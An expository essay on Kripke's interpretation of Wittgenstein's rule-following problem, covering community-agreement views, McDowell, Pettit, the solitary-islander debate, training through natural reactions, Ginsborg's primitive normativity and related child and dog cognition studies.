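People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 19 + 19 with 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means an odd operation without carrying, and 28 is correct.

The last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone *will* do. If the woman means addition, she *should* answer 125, even on a day when she is tired and writes 115.

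### How Kripke brings in the community

Kripke finds no fact that answers the sceptic, and he reads Wittgenstein as accepting this. He compares the position to David Hume's on causation. Hume looked for a necessary connection when one billiard ball strikes another, found none, and explained talk of causes by the fact that events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first. On this view, we cannot say that one event caused another if we consider only a single collision. Kripke thinks we also cannot say that a person means something by a word if we consider her in isolation.

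So he gives up asking what fact would make "Jones means addition by 'plus'" true, and asks instead when people are entitled to say it and what use it is to them. He calls this a sceptical solution.

Suppose Jones is working alone. He feels confident that the answer is 125 and writes it down, but he can't justify it further. If his confidence is all there is to go by, any other answer he felt confident of would be just as good. In a classroom, his teacher has her own inclination to say 125, and she can compare his answers with hers. She will say that he means addition if he agrees with her often enough, especially on easy sums. When they differ, she can look at how he got his answer. An answer of 115 suggests that he forgot to carry, so she still counts him as adding. But after enough answers like 5, which don't suggest a slip of that kind, she would stop saying that he means addition by "plus".

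Sorting people in this way is useful, because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

On Kripke's reading, the teacher is entitled to say that Jones has grasped addition because his answers match hers, and no shared grasp explains the match. This reverses the usual explanation, that Jones and his teacher both answer 125 because they have both grasped addition. It is a brute fact that people generally agree, and without this agreement the practice of saying what others mean would collapse. Kripke takes a form of life to be the set of responses in which people agree, together with the way these responses connect with their activities. People who agreed in giving quus-like answers would share another form of life, which we would find incomprehensible. A psychologist might still explain why human brains respond alike, but not by saying that people had all grasped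 the same meaning beforehand.

Pettit says that "he is following a rule" becomes an honorific as a result. It marks Jones as one of us, but doesn't imply that he is literally controlling his answers to conform to a rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia develops a more serious difficulty from arguments by Boghossian and others. Kripke needs conditions under which people may say that Jones means addition, and those conditions work as a rule for using that sentence. Suppose the rule is to say it when Jones's answers mostly agree with one's own. The sceptic can ask what makes this the rule, rather than one that says to use the sentence when his answers mostly agree until New Year and mostly disagree from then on. Everything people have said about Jones so far fits both rules. If no fact singles out the ordinary rule, the sceptical solution has no more content than "plus" had. If some fact does, it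 is hard to see why there couldn't have been such a fact about "plus".

One response is that Kripke gives up less than he seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes the target of the sceptical argument as a "classical realist" view of meaning, on which a speaker first singles out a property and then makes it the standard for her word. George Wilson argues that we need to reject only this view. Even without it, he thinks, there can be facts about what people mean. Philosophers dispute whether his version escapes the sceptical argument.

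### Everyone makes the same slip

Near the end of his book, Kripke rejects a theory on which the community's dispositions determine which answer is correct, as the woman's own dispositions could not. On this theory, the value of "plus" is by definition whatever nearly everybody would give, so Smith's 28 is wrong because nearly everyone else is disposed to say 38. Kripke regards this as the dispositional theory on a larger scale, and says that Wittgenstein did not hold it. Blackburn (1984) and Boghossian both pressed the difficulty that a community has finitely many members with finite brains, and its members can share a mistake.

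This can happen without anyone being stupid. A valley has fourteen farms. One autumn, seven of them deliver 48 sacks of grain each to the common barn and the other seven deliver 39 each. The people of the valley learned to add on short columns, where the units always come to less than 100. They add up the units, write down the last digit and carry the digit before it. With fourteen numbers to add, the units come to 119, since seven eights are 56 and seven nines are 63. They write 9 and carry 1, when they should carry 11. The tens come to 49, the carried 1 makes 50, and they get 509 instead of 609.

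Everyone who does the sum gets 509, and checking it in the usual way gives 509 again. Years later, a girl copies the old column onto a slate that is too small for it, so she adds it in two halves. The seven 48s make 336 and the seven 39s make 273, for a total of 609. The units stay below 100 in each half, so the habit of carrying only one digit causes no error. The others try her way and get 609 too. They compare the two workings, find that the old one left out ten tens, and conclude that the old total was wrong.

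If the correct answer were the one that the community was disposed to give, 509 would have been correct when everyone gave it. The girl would have started a change in arithmetic rather than found a mistake, and nothing would explain why the barn held a hundred sacks more than the correct total. Blackburn says that nobody can seriously deny that words can be used correctly or incorrectly, at least in a minimal sense, because this is what distinguishes a judgement from noise. The theory loses this distinction for the valley's sums, because it implies that the whole valley could never be wrong about them.

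A defender of the theory could say that the relevant disposition isn't the first answer people give, but the one they stick to after checking. Reiland reports a similar proposal by Jared Warren, though it concerns the contents of a single mind. Warren counts only responses that stay stable through checking and rechecking in normal situations, where nothing interferes with the person's thinking. Smith seems to be a problem for him because she forgets to carry when she rechecks too, so Warren would have to treat her forgetting as interference. The same problem arises for the whole valley, where for years every check gave 509. To get 609, the defender has to say that the girl's check counts for more than all the others. Her method is better in that it gives the right sum, but the theory was supposed to explain what makes a sum right. Andrea Guardo raises the general worry that the dispositionalist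 has no justification for privileging the dispositions that leave out mistakes over the wider set that includes them.

Having more neighbours check the column would not have helped, because they all carried only one digit. They would have been like the person Wittgenstein imagines in §265, who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The girl's slate helped because her way of adding didn't depend on the habit that caused the mistake.

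The sceptic may ask why the people of the valley weren't using a bent kind of addition all along, one that drops a hundred when the column is long. But when they saw 609, they took the two totals to conflict, gave one of them up, and looked for what had gone wrong. If they had agreed that there were 609 sacks in the barn and gone on writing 509 as the sum, they would have been more like Wittgenstein's pupil, who could count 1002 sheep and still write 1004. This doesn't refute the sceptic, who can give "conflict" and "sack" bent meanings as well. But once he grants that they were adding, 509 was wrong from the start, and would have been wrong even if the girl had owned a bigger slate and nobody had ever found out.

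Kripke can accept much of this. On his reading, Wittgenstein describes how people calculate without asking anyone's permission and correct each other when they differ, but he doesn't define the right answer to a new sum. If everyone agrees on an answer, Kripke says, it follows only that nobody will feel justified in calling it wrong. That was true of the valley until the girl came along with her slate. Afterwards its people felt justified in saying that the total had been 609 all along, and talking about the past in this way is also part of how people use sums.

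### What people agree in

If human agreement decided what is true, as the objector in §241 takes Wittgenstein to hold, then "the farms delivered 509 sacks" would have been true for as long as everybody in the valley believed it. Wittgenstein distinguishes agreement in opinions from agreement in language. The people in the valley shared a false opinion about how many sacks there were, but they also shared ways of adding, counting and comparing totals, which they could use to show that the opinion was false.

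Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, cites other remarks in which Wittgenstein makes the same distinction for colours. Wittgenstein asks whether we find out if something is red by getting a number of people to look at it and seeing which colour word occurs to most of them. Nobody learned to judge colours that way. People call a thing red without consulting anyone, and they nearly always agree. If they didn't, words like "red" would be useless as colour words, but their agreement is not part of what anyone reports in saying that a tomato is red. Similarly, a driver at a signpost doesn't ask other motorists which way it points, although signposts would be useless if drivers all took them differently.

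In lectures in 1939, Wittgenstein imagined people multiplying numbers with a thousand digits. After a certain point their results differ, and they keep differing however often anyone checks. He asked whether there would be a right result that somebody might have found, and answered, "This has ceased to be a calculation." Malcolm takes this to show that multiplication requires a consensus, and says that Wittgenstein calls it a consensus of action, in which people do the same thing and react in the same way.

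In the valley, people agreed on a wrong answer, but their checks could settle the matter once somebody found a suitable one. The people in the lecture disagree and have no check that restores agreement. They lose the practice in which one result could be right and another wrong, and they can't get it back by voting for the most popular product.

Agreement might therefore *enable* correctness. Without a good deal of it, there would be no practice of adding, and so no right or wrong answers. Or agreement might *constitute* correctness, so that the right answer just is the one people agree on. Someone can accept the enabling thesis and reject the constituting one, just as air makes speech possible without making what anybody says true. The valley counts against the constituting thesis but not the enabling one, since an established practice of adding exposed the error.

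### Describing a practice from inside

McDowell (1984) traces the trouble to a choice that the sceptic seems to force on everyone. Either understanding is always interpretation, which leads to the regress, or beneath all interpretation there is a basic level of trained responses that are neither right nor wrong. A philosopher who starts from that basic level must then explain how a response can be correct, for instance by comparing the responses of many people. McDowell thinks this can't be done. If there are no norms at the basic level, he says, meaning will come to seem an illusion.

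He agrees that people often respond without interpreting. Calling something green can be like crying "Help!" when drowning, simply a reaction one has learned. But he warns against concluding that the response must be a mere noise with a cause. Training in the practice of adding lets someone write 125 both immediately and correctly. She doesn't interpret anything, but she is still giving an answer, which can be right or wrong.

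An outsider who described the valley without using words for right and wrong would miss this. He could report that many people made the marks 509, that a girl made the marks 609, and that the others then crossed out their marks and copied hers. His report could be accurate, but a reader couldn't learn from it whether they were correcting a mistake, following a fashion, or giving in to a bully. To say which, he would have to describe them as adding, and that already involves the idea that some totals are wrong. McDowell holds that no one can describe the practice from outside in norm-free terms and then show that it contains norms.

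McDowell's main target was an earlier reading of Wittgenstein by Crispin Wright, on which individuals can be out of step with their community but the community itself has no standard to meet. McDowell calls one consequence of that reading a kind of idealism and points out that it would reach far beyond mathematics. Marie McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, describes McDowell as trying to clear Wittgenstein of the charge that the community's inclinations somehow determine what is correct in a new case. In his article on Kripke's book, Wright (1984) says he overemphasized anti-realist premises in his earlier arguments. He still wants to say that a would-be private linguist and a community are not, in the end, in the same predicament.

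McDowell seems right that matching noises alone, however many, cannot make an answer correct. But he doesn't explain how anyone gets into the practice. A baby's noises can presumably be described without norms, yet a few years later the same child is giving wrong answers and correcting them. McDowell can say that training brings this about and that philosophy need not rebuild the practice from simpler materials. That will disappoint a reader who wanted to know how this is possible for creatures like us. Hannah Ginsborg's answer to Kripke is partly an attempt to give a better explanation. On her view, a learner can take a step to be fitting before she grasps any rule.

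### Treating disagreement as a problem

Pettit also wants to give a better account without making the sceptic's concessions. He starts from creatures who are otherwise like us but don't yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to do so. He models this on David Lewis's explanation of conventions, in which people without any conventions repeatedly face problems such as which side of the road to take, follow precedent, and end up with something that functions as a convention.

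The hard cases are what Pettit calls basic rules, such as the rule for telling whether something is crimson or is a game. People follow these rules without a definition to consult, using only examples that fit endlessly many classes. On Pettit's account, examples sensitise the learner, so that she extrapolates in one way and not in others. A pigeon could have this kind of disposition too. But the creatures Pettit describes also act together and teach their young, so they need to treat the class as common to them all. When two of them disagree about whether a thing belongs to it, they assume that at least one of them is not operating properly, rather than each going on in their own way.

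That assumption allows for mistakes in a way that a plain disposition doesn't. The valley's people behave as Pettit's creatures would. When the girl gets 609 and the others get 509, they go back over both workings until they find what went wrong, and the majority accepts her answer. Nobody says that the answer is 609 for her and 509 for the rest, and they don't take a vote, which she would have lost.

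Pettit's view that people mostly follow rules by habit also helps explain why the slip could last so long. He compares habit to a cowboy who lets the cattle wander ahead and rides behind them, ready to turn back any that stray. The cowboy is in control even on a day when he never has to step in. Likewise, someone can answer out of habit while remaining ready to check any answer that conflicts with something else she believes. If she mistakes a pepper for a tomato, she will notice when she bites into it. For years people in the valley had no such warning, because nobody counted the sacks.

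The weak point is the phrase "not operating properly". If it means failing to track the right class, then Pettit has explained rule-following by assuming creatures who already grasp that there is a right class. Alexander Miller raised a worry of this kind about Pettit's earlier work, and Pettit presents the newer account partly as a response to him. Pettit could reply that at first the creatures need only treat disagreement as something to resolve, perhaps because they can't hunt or build together while it lasts. But they could also resolve it by bullying one side into silence. The outcome is a correction only if they are looking for what went wrong, and it is not clear that they could do that without already having some notion of going wrong.

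### The islander

Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe learned to count in England before his shipwreck. Suppose that on the island he adds 4,317 and 2,886 and gets 7,203, and that nobody else ever does this sum. He is right, and if he had forgotten the first carry and written 7,193, he would have been wrong. Actual agreement on this sum can't make 7,203 correct, because there isn't any. Crusoe's case therefore separates the two theses more cleanly than the valley does. The constituting thesis fails for his sum unless it is changed to appeal to what others *would* say, and the valley example has shown what is wrong with that. The enabling thesis remains possible, because he may well owe his technique to people who agreed about sums.

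The test case for the enabling thesis is an islander who has been alone since birth. Malcolm complains that writers keep confusing him with Defoe's Crusoe, who grew up among other people. Everyone agrees that people can follow rules alone, as they do when they work out their taxes. The dispute is over whether someone who had never met another human being could follow a rule at all.

Malcolm thinks that a solitary person could not have a language, and believes that Wittgenstein thought so too. Baker and Hacker (1990), in *Malcolm on Language and Rules*, reply that agreement in judgments is necessary only for a *shared* language. Others must be able to learn a solitary person's language, but nobody need actually have learned it. Malcolm finds this a dull version of Wittgenstein's idea, and objects that Wittgenstein says language, not just shared language, would come to an end without agreement.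 Baker and Hacker answer that their version is less striking but true.

Wittgenstein's texts don't settle the question. Malcolm's best evidence comes from a manuscript of the early 1940s. In it, Wittgenstein imagines a caveman who draws a regular pattern on the wall to amuse himself, and says that our being able to state a rule that fits the pattern doesn't mean the caveman is acting according to one. He asks whether a thrush that keeps repeating a phrase gives itself a rule each time. He also imagines two chimpanzees. If one scratches a figure in the earth and the other scratches a series of them, neither has given or followed a rule, whatever went on in their minds. But if there were something like instruction, with successful and failed attempts, reward and punishment, we would say that one writes down rules and the other follows them. He also asks whether a solitary person could calculate,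 and whether this is perhaps like asking whether a solitary person could carry on a trade. He leaves this unanswered, and Malcolm thinks the comparison holds while Baker and Hacker think it doesn't.

Baker and Hacker cite an early draft of §243 against Malcolm. They report that Wittgenstein says there that there could be people who know only language-games that one plays by oneself. In the published remark, he says just that we could imagine people who spoke only in monologue, and Malcolm suggests that they might be monks who took a vow after a normal childhood. Malcolm's suggestion fits the published wording but fits the draft badly, since the monks would know plenty of other language-games. However, Wittgenstein dropped the stronger wording, and he doesn't say in either version how these people grew up.

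Malcolm's philosophical argument rests on the distinction in §202 between following a rule and merely thinking one is following it. Malcolm holds that this distinction would not apply to a person who had always been alone, because his marks would have no use independent of what he happened to do with them.

But a lifelong islander could do more than decorate his cave. Suppose he keeps 68 goats in one pen and 57 in another, and has cut a notch for each goat on two sticks. One evening he drives them all into one pen, touching a notch as each goat passes, and one notch is left over. He searches the hillside and finds nothing. He drives them through again, more slowly, and this time the goats and notches match. From then on he blocks half the gate so that two goats can't pass at once. It is natural to say that he made a mistake the first time and has found out how. The thrush doesn't correct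 itself like this, and neither does the caveman as Wittgenstein describes him. The chimpanzees who seem to have rules do show something similar, with failed attempts and punishment, but another animal does the correcting. Wittgenstein's examples support the view that following a rule requires correction, but they don't show that the correction has to come from someone else.

Malcolm could reply that "mistake" is our word for what the islander did, and that all he did was become dissatisfied and try again. But an observer who described the valley without norms could say the same about it. Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, raises a question about Crusoe that gives a stronger reason for doubt. If Crusoe talks to himself for years, his use of words might slip without his noticing. He can discover a slip in his counting by checking his goats, but he has no similar check on a slow drift in what he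 calls blue. In company, someone who drifts alone soon finds himself at odds with his neighbours. A whole community can still drift together, though, so the argument seems to show only that other people are an excellent safeguard, perhaps one that no rich language could do without. It doesn't show that a man with goats and notches has no rule at all.

Kripke thinks Wittgenstein's view leaves room for an isolated Crusoe to follow rules. He says it implies that if we think of Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. An individual *considered* in isolation can't be said to follow a rule, whether or not he lives on an island. The same is true of a clerk in a crowded office if we look only at facts about her and leave out everyone's standards for adding.

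On this view, the lifelong islander can count goats without companions, provided he behaves in a way that people who add could recognise as counting. Kripke's position is then fairly close to Baker and Hacker's. The enabling thesis still holds in a weaker form. People who judge that the islander miscounted use standards they have because they agree with one another, but it doesn't follow that he had to agree with anybody in order to miscount.

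## Pointing gestures and first lessons: how natural reactions make training possible

The people who would judge that the islander had miscounted learned to count through lessons that began before they could understand an explanation. Wittgenstein says in §5 that teaching a child to talk is training rather than explaining. Training has to build on the ways a child already reacts. In §185, he compares the pupil who writes 1004 to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist. The comparison shows what happens when a teacher can't rely on one of these reactions.

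Suppose a father points to a cup on a shelf so that his daughter will look at it, but she looks back along his arm at the wall behind him. He says "No, there!" and points again with more emphasis, and she studies the wall more closely. He draws an arrow, but she reads it from head to tail. If she could already talk, he would tell her to start from the wrist, but pointing was supposed to help him teach her to talk. He could carry her to the shelf and put her hand on the cup. After enough of this she might come to look the usual way, but only because she has other reactions he can rely on, such as taking an interest in what she touches and connecting it with the gesture just before.

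Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, points out that Wittgenstein's German word for training, *Abrichtung*, is the ordinary word for training dogs, goats or magpies. In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in English, Wittgenstein says he uses "trained" much as people use it of animals that learn by example, reward and punishment. This does not liken the learner to a machine, since, as Valeri says, it would be odd to describe even a horse that has learned to jump a fence as jumping mechanically. The comparison with animals removes the assumption that the learner can already think in some language. The *Investigations* opens with Augustine's account of learning to speak by watching his elders and working out what they meant. Wittgenstein objects in §32 that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country and already had a language, but not the one spoken there.

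### A first lesson

In §208, the teacher wants to explain "same" and "regular" to someone who has no such words in any language. Suppose she draws one dot, then two, then three, and wants the pupil to go on with four, five and six.

The pupil first has to look at the dots, rather than at the teacher's face or the blunt end of her pencil. She can direct him by pointing if he reacts in the usual way and looks where she points. In §6, Wittgenstein describes a teacher who points to a slab and says "slab". He calls this "ostensive teaching" rather than "ostensive definition" because the child can't yet ask what something is called.

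Then the pupil has to copy her. She can't tell him to, since he wouldn't understand, and she can't show him what copying is, since a demonstration helps only a child who copies what he sees. She could hold his hand and move it, as the teacher in §143 does with a child learning to write the numerals from 0 to 9. But Wittgenstein adds that getting the child to understand depends on whether he goes on to write them by himself. The pupil also has to copy the right part of what she does. If she coughs before each group of dots, he has to leave out the cough, as most children will.

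When he draws something, she smiles or says "No!" and holds him back. This helps only if he takes a smile as encouragement. A child who enjoyed frowns as others enjoy smiles would move further from the right answer with every correction, and she couldn't cure this by frowning at him for it. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein has a teacher say "That's right" and calls the expression the bearer of a tone of voice and a gesture. The first "right" and "no" can therefore affect the pupil before he knows them as words. (Developers who score a language model's replies don't need it to like praise, because their procedure changes its connection strengths directly.)

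Finally, he has to draw four dots, which she has never shown him. She makes a gesture that means "and so on", and Wittgenstein compares its function to that of pointing at an object or a place. A pupil could take it as a signal to stop or to start again from one dot. In §145 the teacher underlines figures and writes them beneath one another to bring out a pattern, and at some point the pupil either goes on by himself or doesn't. If he doesn't, she can try other examples and emphases, but eventually he has to take a step she hasn't shown him.

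These reactions don't give him a rule by themselves. In §6, Wittgenstein compares the teacher's pointing to connecting a rod and a lever, which makes a brake only when the rest of the mechanism is in place. One child learns to fetch a slab on hearing "slab", and another learns to stand on it. Both saw the same pointing and heard the same word, but they understand it differently because their training differed. The same training can also succeed with one learner and fail with another. Valeri observes that you can't train a magpie as you would a horse, and that even two magpies may respond differently to the same training.

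In §206 Wittgenstein asks who is right if people react differently to the same order after the same training. Instead of answering, he imagines an explorer in a country whose language is quite strange to her. He says that the common behaviour of mankind is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language. An interpreter therefore relies on shared reactions as much as a teacher does. Suppose the explorer sees a woman call out and a boy run to fetch water. The next day the woman makes the same sounds, and another boy scowls and walks off the other way. The explorer thinks the first boy obeyed an order and the second defied it, partly because she knows what sulking looks like. If these people scowled when they were glad to help, she would find it much harder to tell which boy had obeyed.

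As with the signpost in §198, though, these reactions don't explain what makes it right to fetch water on hearing those sounds.

### From crying to "it hurts"

Words for pain are taught by building on a natural reaction, which the words can then replace. In §244, a child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences as new pain-behaviour. An objector asks whether "pain" therefore really means crying. Wittgenstein answers that the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe it.

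A small boy falls on gravel and howls. His aunt blows on his knee and says, "Ow, that hurts!" Some weeks later he falls again and says "ow", and at four he says, "My knee hurts." She was able to teach him these words because he howled when he was hurt and she reacted by looking after him. She didn't teach him by pointing to the pain and naming it, which would have been impossible.

The aunt's reaction matters as much as the boy's. In §§540–545 of *Zettel*, a collection of remarks that Wittgenstein cut from his typescripts, he observes, as Valeri reports, that people tend the part that hurts when someone else is in pain, just as they tend their own injuries. He calls this behaviour primitive because it is the prototype of a way of thinking and not the result of thought. In §542, he says that we get the order backwards if we explain it by a belief, reached by analogy with our own case, that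 the other person is in pain too. The aunt picks the boy up without first concluding from his howl that he has what she has when she falls. Only a person who already responds this way later learns to wonder whether a child is making a fuss about nothing.

In §257, an objector says that if people showed no outward signs of pain, it would be impossible to teach a child the word "toothache". The aunt would be worse off than the father with the cup, who could at least put his daughter's hand on the cup. She could say "hurts" whenever she saw the boy's skin scrape on gravel, but he might reasonably take it as a word for scrapes. The objector suggests that a child genius could invent a name for the sensation himself. Wittgenstein replies that naming makes sense only if a great deal is already in place in the language, such as a role for the new word.

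The boy can soon use the word to do things he couldn't do by howling. He can say that his knee hurt yesterday, or that it hurts less than his elbow. He can also say that it hurts when it doesn't, to get out of a walk, and Wittgenstein remarks in §249 that lying is a language-game that one has to learn. His aunt can accuse him of exaggerating, though it would make no sense to accuse a newborn of this for crying too loudly. The lesson therefore starts from the natural reaction, but that reaction doesn't contain the standards by which people later judge what he says.

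*On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the last year and a half of Wittgenstein's life, applies a similar idea to confidence in general. In §358 he says he would like to regard a certain kind of certainty as a form of life, but adds that this is very badly expressed and probably badly thought. In §359 he wants to conceive of it as something beyond being justified or unjustified, "as something animal". In §475 he proposes to regard man as an animal, a primitive being to whom one grants instinct but not reasoning. These remarks are the best evidence for a biological reading of "form of life", although his doubts about the wording make it risky to rely on them heavily. Valeri takes §475 as advice on how to look at people for a while, and denies that it reduces them to animals. Her reading seems right, since §475 concerns what we must assume about a creature for it to have a primitive means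 of communication, and the boy with the sore knee soon has much more than that.

### Who follows a pointing hand

Philosophers like to illustrate natural reactions with pets, but two of these illustrations are mistaken, or at least far too general. Valeri quotes Hans-Johann Glock's remark that a child will look where one points while a cat will look at the finger, and she opens her article by quoting the novelist David Foster Wallace, who says the same about dogs.

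Psychologists usually test this by hiding food or a toy in one of two containers and pointing to the one that holds it. A subject who ignores the gesture will choose correctly about half the time. If the hand is between the containers, the person in §185 will choose the wrong one every time, so an experimenter could tell him apart from someone who is guessing.

Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *One-Year-Olds Comprehend the Communicative Intentions Behind Gestures in a Hiding Game*, tested sixty children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. All three age groups used both an adult's pointing and her gaze to find a hidden toy. Hare, Brown, Williamson and colleagues (2002), in *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs*, found that dogs used such signals better than chimpanzees did. Wolves raised by people lacked the dogs' skill, but puppies only weeks old had it, even those with little human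 contact. The researchers concluded that domestication had given dogs this ability. Miklósi, Pongrácz, Lakatos and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparative Study of the Use of Visual Communicative Signals*, found no significant difference between cats and dogs in following a point to find food.

Later work supports part of this picture. *Early-Emerging and Highly Heritable Sensitivity to Human Communication in Dogs* (Bray, Gnanadesikan, Horschler and colleagues, 2021) tested 375 puppies at about eight weeks old. The puppies were good at following a point and showed no sign of having to learn how during the test. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in how well they did it. The largest replication, the ManyDogs Project's *ManyDogs 1* (2023), tested 455 dogs at twenty sites. The dogs followed a point more often than chance, but less often than in earlier studies.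 It made no significant difference whether the experimenter first made eye contact and said the dog's name.

The comparisons with wolves and apes are less secure. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2008) gave their conclusion in their title, *Wolves Outperform Dogs in Following Human Social Cues*. Lyn, Russell and Hopkins (2010), in *The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes*, found that apes raised around human language did better than apes raised in standard captivity. So a chimpanzee's failure may be due to its upbringing rather than its species.

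Point-following complicates the idea that natural reactions are those people have without teaching. A child of 14 months has lived for more than a year among people who point at things, so her success doesn't show that she needed no experience. The puppies are better evidence that such a response can appear almost untaught, but they don't show that it does so in children. Wittgenstein's argument doesn't depend on settling this, because it requires only that a child have some responses that didn't come from explanations. She could have picked up point-following from daily life without anyone explaining it to her.

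The animals also show that these responses are not enough. A dog looks where someone points, stops when it hears a sharp "No!" and repeats what earns it a biscuit, but it doesn't learn to count.

### A step that fits before there is a rule

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) gives an account of what a child has that the dog lacks. It begins with a child who has just learned to count by twos. She has reached 40 and says "42" without hesitating, and someone asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". If she learned the series by doing additions, she can explain that 40 and 2 make 42. But if she learned it as children learn to count by ones, by listening to others and joining in, she may have no idea what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". Ginsborg finds it plausible that she would still be surprised at the suggestion and insist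 that 42 comes next.

Ginsborg takes this insistence at face value. The child regards 42 as the fitting thing to say after what she has said so far, but she doesn't think it fits *because* it accords with a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. Another child follows an adult's example and puts green things in a box before she has the concept green. She feels that a green spoon belongs in the box and a blue one doesn't.

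A parrot can also learn to say "green" when it sees green things. Its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün". Even if everything in the lessons was opaque and inedible as well as green, the parrot will still say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. Its training doesn't explain that, but its innate tendency to go on from the training in this way does. Ginsborg thinks training and innate tendency also explain why the child says "42", without any appeal to the child's sense that 42 is fitting. The child finds 42 fitting because she is naturally disposed to say it, and she differs from the parrot in her attitude to what she says. Ginsborg later extends the idea to pointing. People look from wrist to fingertip, and they also take the gesture to call for looking that way.

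Ginsborg argues against saying that the child has already grasped the rule but can't put it into words, because counting by twos could not then be how she comes to grasp it. If the child had only a parrot's disposition, it would be hard to see how getting better at counting could bring her closer to the rule. But if she sees the steps as belonging together, she has started towards grasping it. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein has an objector say that someone who continues a series without being able to state the rule must grasp it intuitively. "But why the rule?" he asks, and suggests that the person may grasp just how he ought to go on now. Ginsborg uses this remark against McDowell, who describes a person continuing the series as putting into practice her understanding of "add 2". She objects that the pupil in §185 is still acquiring that understanding.

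This also gives Ginsborg a reply to Kripke's sceptic about 68 + 57. A woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give sums and, in giving each one, to take it as fitting given her earlier answers. If she forgets to carry and says "115", she has failed to say what she was disposed to regard as fitting. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make sense of calling her answer a mistake, whereas a disposition to give sums would not be enough on its own.

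### Children who object

Experiments on how children respond to other people's mistakes seem to support this. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, had an adult show children of two and three how to play a simple new game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake in the game. In the control condition, it made the same movement in a context where this was not a mistake. Both age groups protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The movement was the same in both conditions, so the children can't have objected just because it looked odd.

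In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult do something once, without any word or sign that this was how one ought to do it. When someone else later acted differently, some of the children objected. The researchers call children of this age "promiscuous normativists". In *Children Across Societies Enforce Conventional Norms but in Culturally Variable Ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies and let each child watch a peer, rather than a puppet, who seemed to be breaking the rules. In every society, children intervened more often than when the peer was following the rules, though how often and in what way varied. This isn't an exact replication, since the children were older and the game was different,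 but it makes it unlikely that children protest only because they attend one kind of nursery or are talking to a puppet.

These findings support the view that children readily treat one way of doing something as the right way, but they don't show that a child takes a step as fitting before she has a rule. The children in the 2008 study had learned a game, so they may have been applying its rule. Those in the 2016 study may have formed a rule from the one action they saw, such as "this is how one does it", and applied it. Both groups also judged departures from something they had already seen, whereas the child who says "42" takes a new step.

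A child could also have the attitude Ginsborg describes without ever protesting. On Ginsborg's account, a child can take 42 as fitting without thinking that another child who says "43" has made a *mistake*, since she might suppose that he is saying a number at random. To regard him as mistaken, she needs a further assumption, such as that he is following the same rule.

A closer test could use one of Ginsborg's own examples, the wooden rods of different lengths that some children use to learn arithmetic. An adult silently lays out rods of two, four, six and eight units, and a puppet adds the nine-unit rod. Suppose a child objects and puts down the ten instead, but can't continue the same pattern with beads or from a different starting length. The child would be close to the state Ginsborg describes, with a sense of what comes next here but no general rule. Yet a critic could say that the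 child has a narrow rule about rods, or that the nine merely gives her an unpleasant feeling. Ginsborg concedes that neither alternative can be definitively ruled out for her own examples. She prefers her view mainly because it answers Kripke.

Ginsborg also claims that the child is *right* to find 42 fitting, which no experiment could show. A psychologist can record that nearly all children go on to 42, or that one goes on to 43, but neither record would show which number is right.

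### Her critics and her replies

That one child raises the same difficulty as the pupil of §185. He finds 43 as fitting as the others find 42, so it looks arbitrary to side with them. Ginsborg denies that the two cases are on a par. In her view, the ordinary intuition that 42 is appropriate outweighs any theoretical reason for treating the children equally, and it doesn't need support from a principle that both would accept. She applies this even to a brilliant child who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 and says "30, 32, 126, 128", which are neighbours of the Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127). Ginsborg says that this child owes us an explanation, while a child who says "10" owes none. This accurately describes how people treat the two children. But the pupil who writes 1004 will say that the teacher owes *him* an explanation, and Ginsborg can answer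 him only by repeating that 1002 fits.

Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, doubts that a child with no conception of what she is doing could see a step as fitting. If she isn't trying to do anything in particular, she can't fail at it, and she is hard to distinguish from the parrot. A sense of fit isn't enough to guide her either, because a rule might require the next step to stand out from the earlier ones. Thornton suggests that she has a *local* conception, which she can express only by showing what she means. She may be sure about bright green toys but baffled by dark green glass. This is an appealing description of a small child, but as he acknowledges, it has drawbacks. The sceptic can ask which local conception she had, just as he asked what the woman meant by "plus". And since a local conception is still a conception, it doesn't explain how a child gets her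 first one.

Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, examines Ginsborg's claim to have escaped the sceptic's regress. Ginsborg argues that a child can't learn the word "same" unless she can already recognise some uses of it as correct. One worry is that the child would then have to learn "correct" in the same way, by recognising some uses of that word as correct. Ginsborg, who credits Haddock with a worry of this kind, replies that the child learns the two words differently. She learns "same" by going on from examples of its use. Teachers use "right" and "no" to get her to go on in the first place, and she learns these words by associating them with natural signs, such as a tone of voice or a restraining hand. She doesn't have to learn what those signs mean, just as she doesn't have to learn which way to look when someone points.

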